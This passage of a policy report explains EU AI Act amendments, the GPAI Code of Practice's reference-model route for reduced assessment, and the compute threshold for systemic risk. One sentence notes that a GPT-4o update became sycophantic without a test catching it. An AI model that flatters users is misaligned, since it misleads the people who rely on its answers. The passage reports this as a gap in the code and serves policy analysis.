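The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The amendments removed the duty to follow a European Commission template for the monitoring plan, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission still plans to issue a voluntary template, along with guidelines on substantial modification, according to its list of planned guidance reproduced in European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June 2026 Schnurr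 still described the modification guidelines as forthcoming. A voluntary template saves providers paperwork, but it may leave regulators with monitoring records that are hard to compare.

Some critics think the amendments did too little for developers. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the changes are more cosmetic than real, because they mainly gave Brussels more time.

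### The reference model in the EU code

The amendments left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The voluntary code for these models allows a developer to do less work on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out three conditions for the new model:

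- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant lightweight benchmark. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

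These benchmarks measure potentially dangerous abilities, so a lower score is safer. A smaller and cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a model with much stronger abilities could not. A qualifying model needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly reports that the code otherwise requires for its most capable models.

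To use a model as the reference, the developer must know enough about it and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The model must also either have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The first option should limit creep from one reference to the next, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment due to its resemblance to a reference seems unable to become a reference itself until the developer completes those parts.

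The second route is weaker, because an older model can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the code. The code gives no number for a "negligible" margin or a "minor" increase, though it calls for a wide safety margin to allow for uncertainty. The third condition covers only differences the developer knows about. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update, so a comparison of benchmark scores would have missed the change in sycophancy.

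A reference can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. For models in general, the code, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a developer to update its report when something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include new tools, a change in how people use the model, and better test methods. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the developer has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

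The law also uses a fixed number to decide which models carry these duties. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that this threshold had covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but might cover hundreds within a few years. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.
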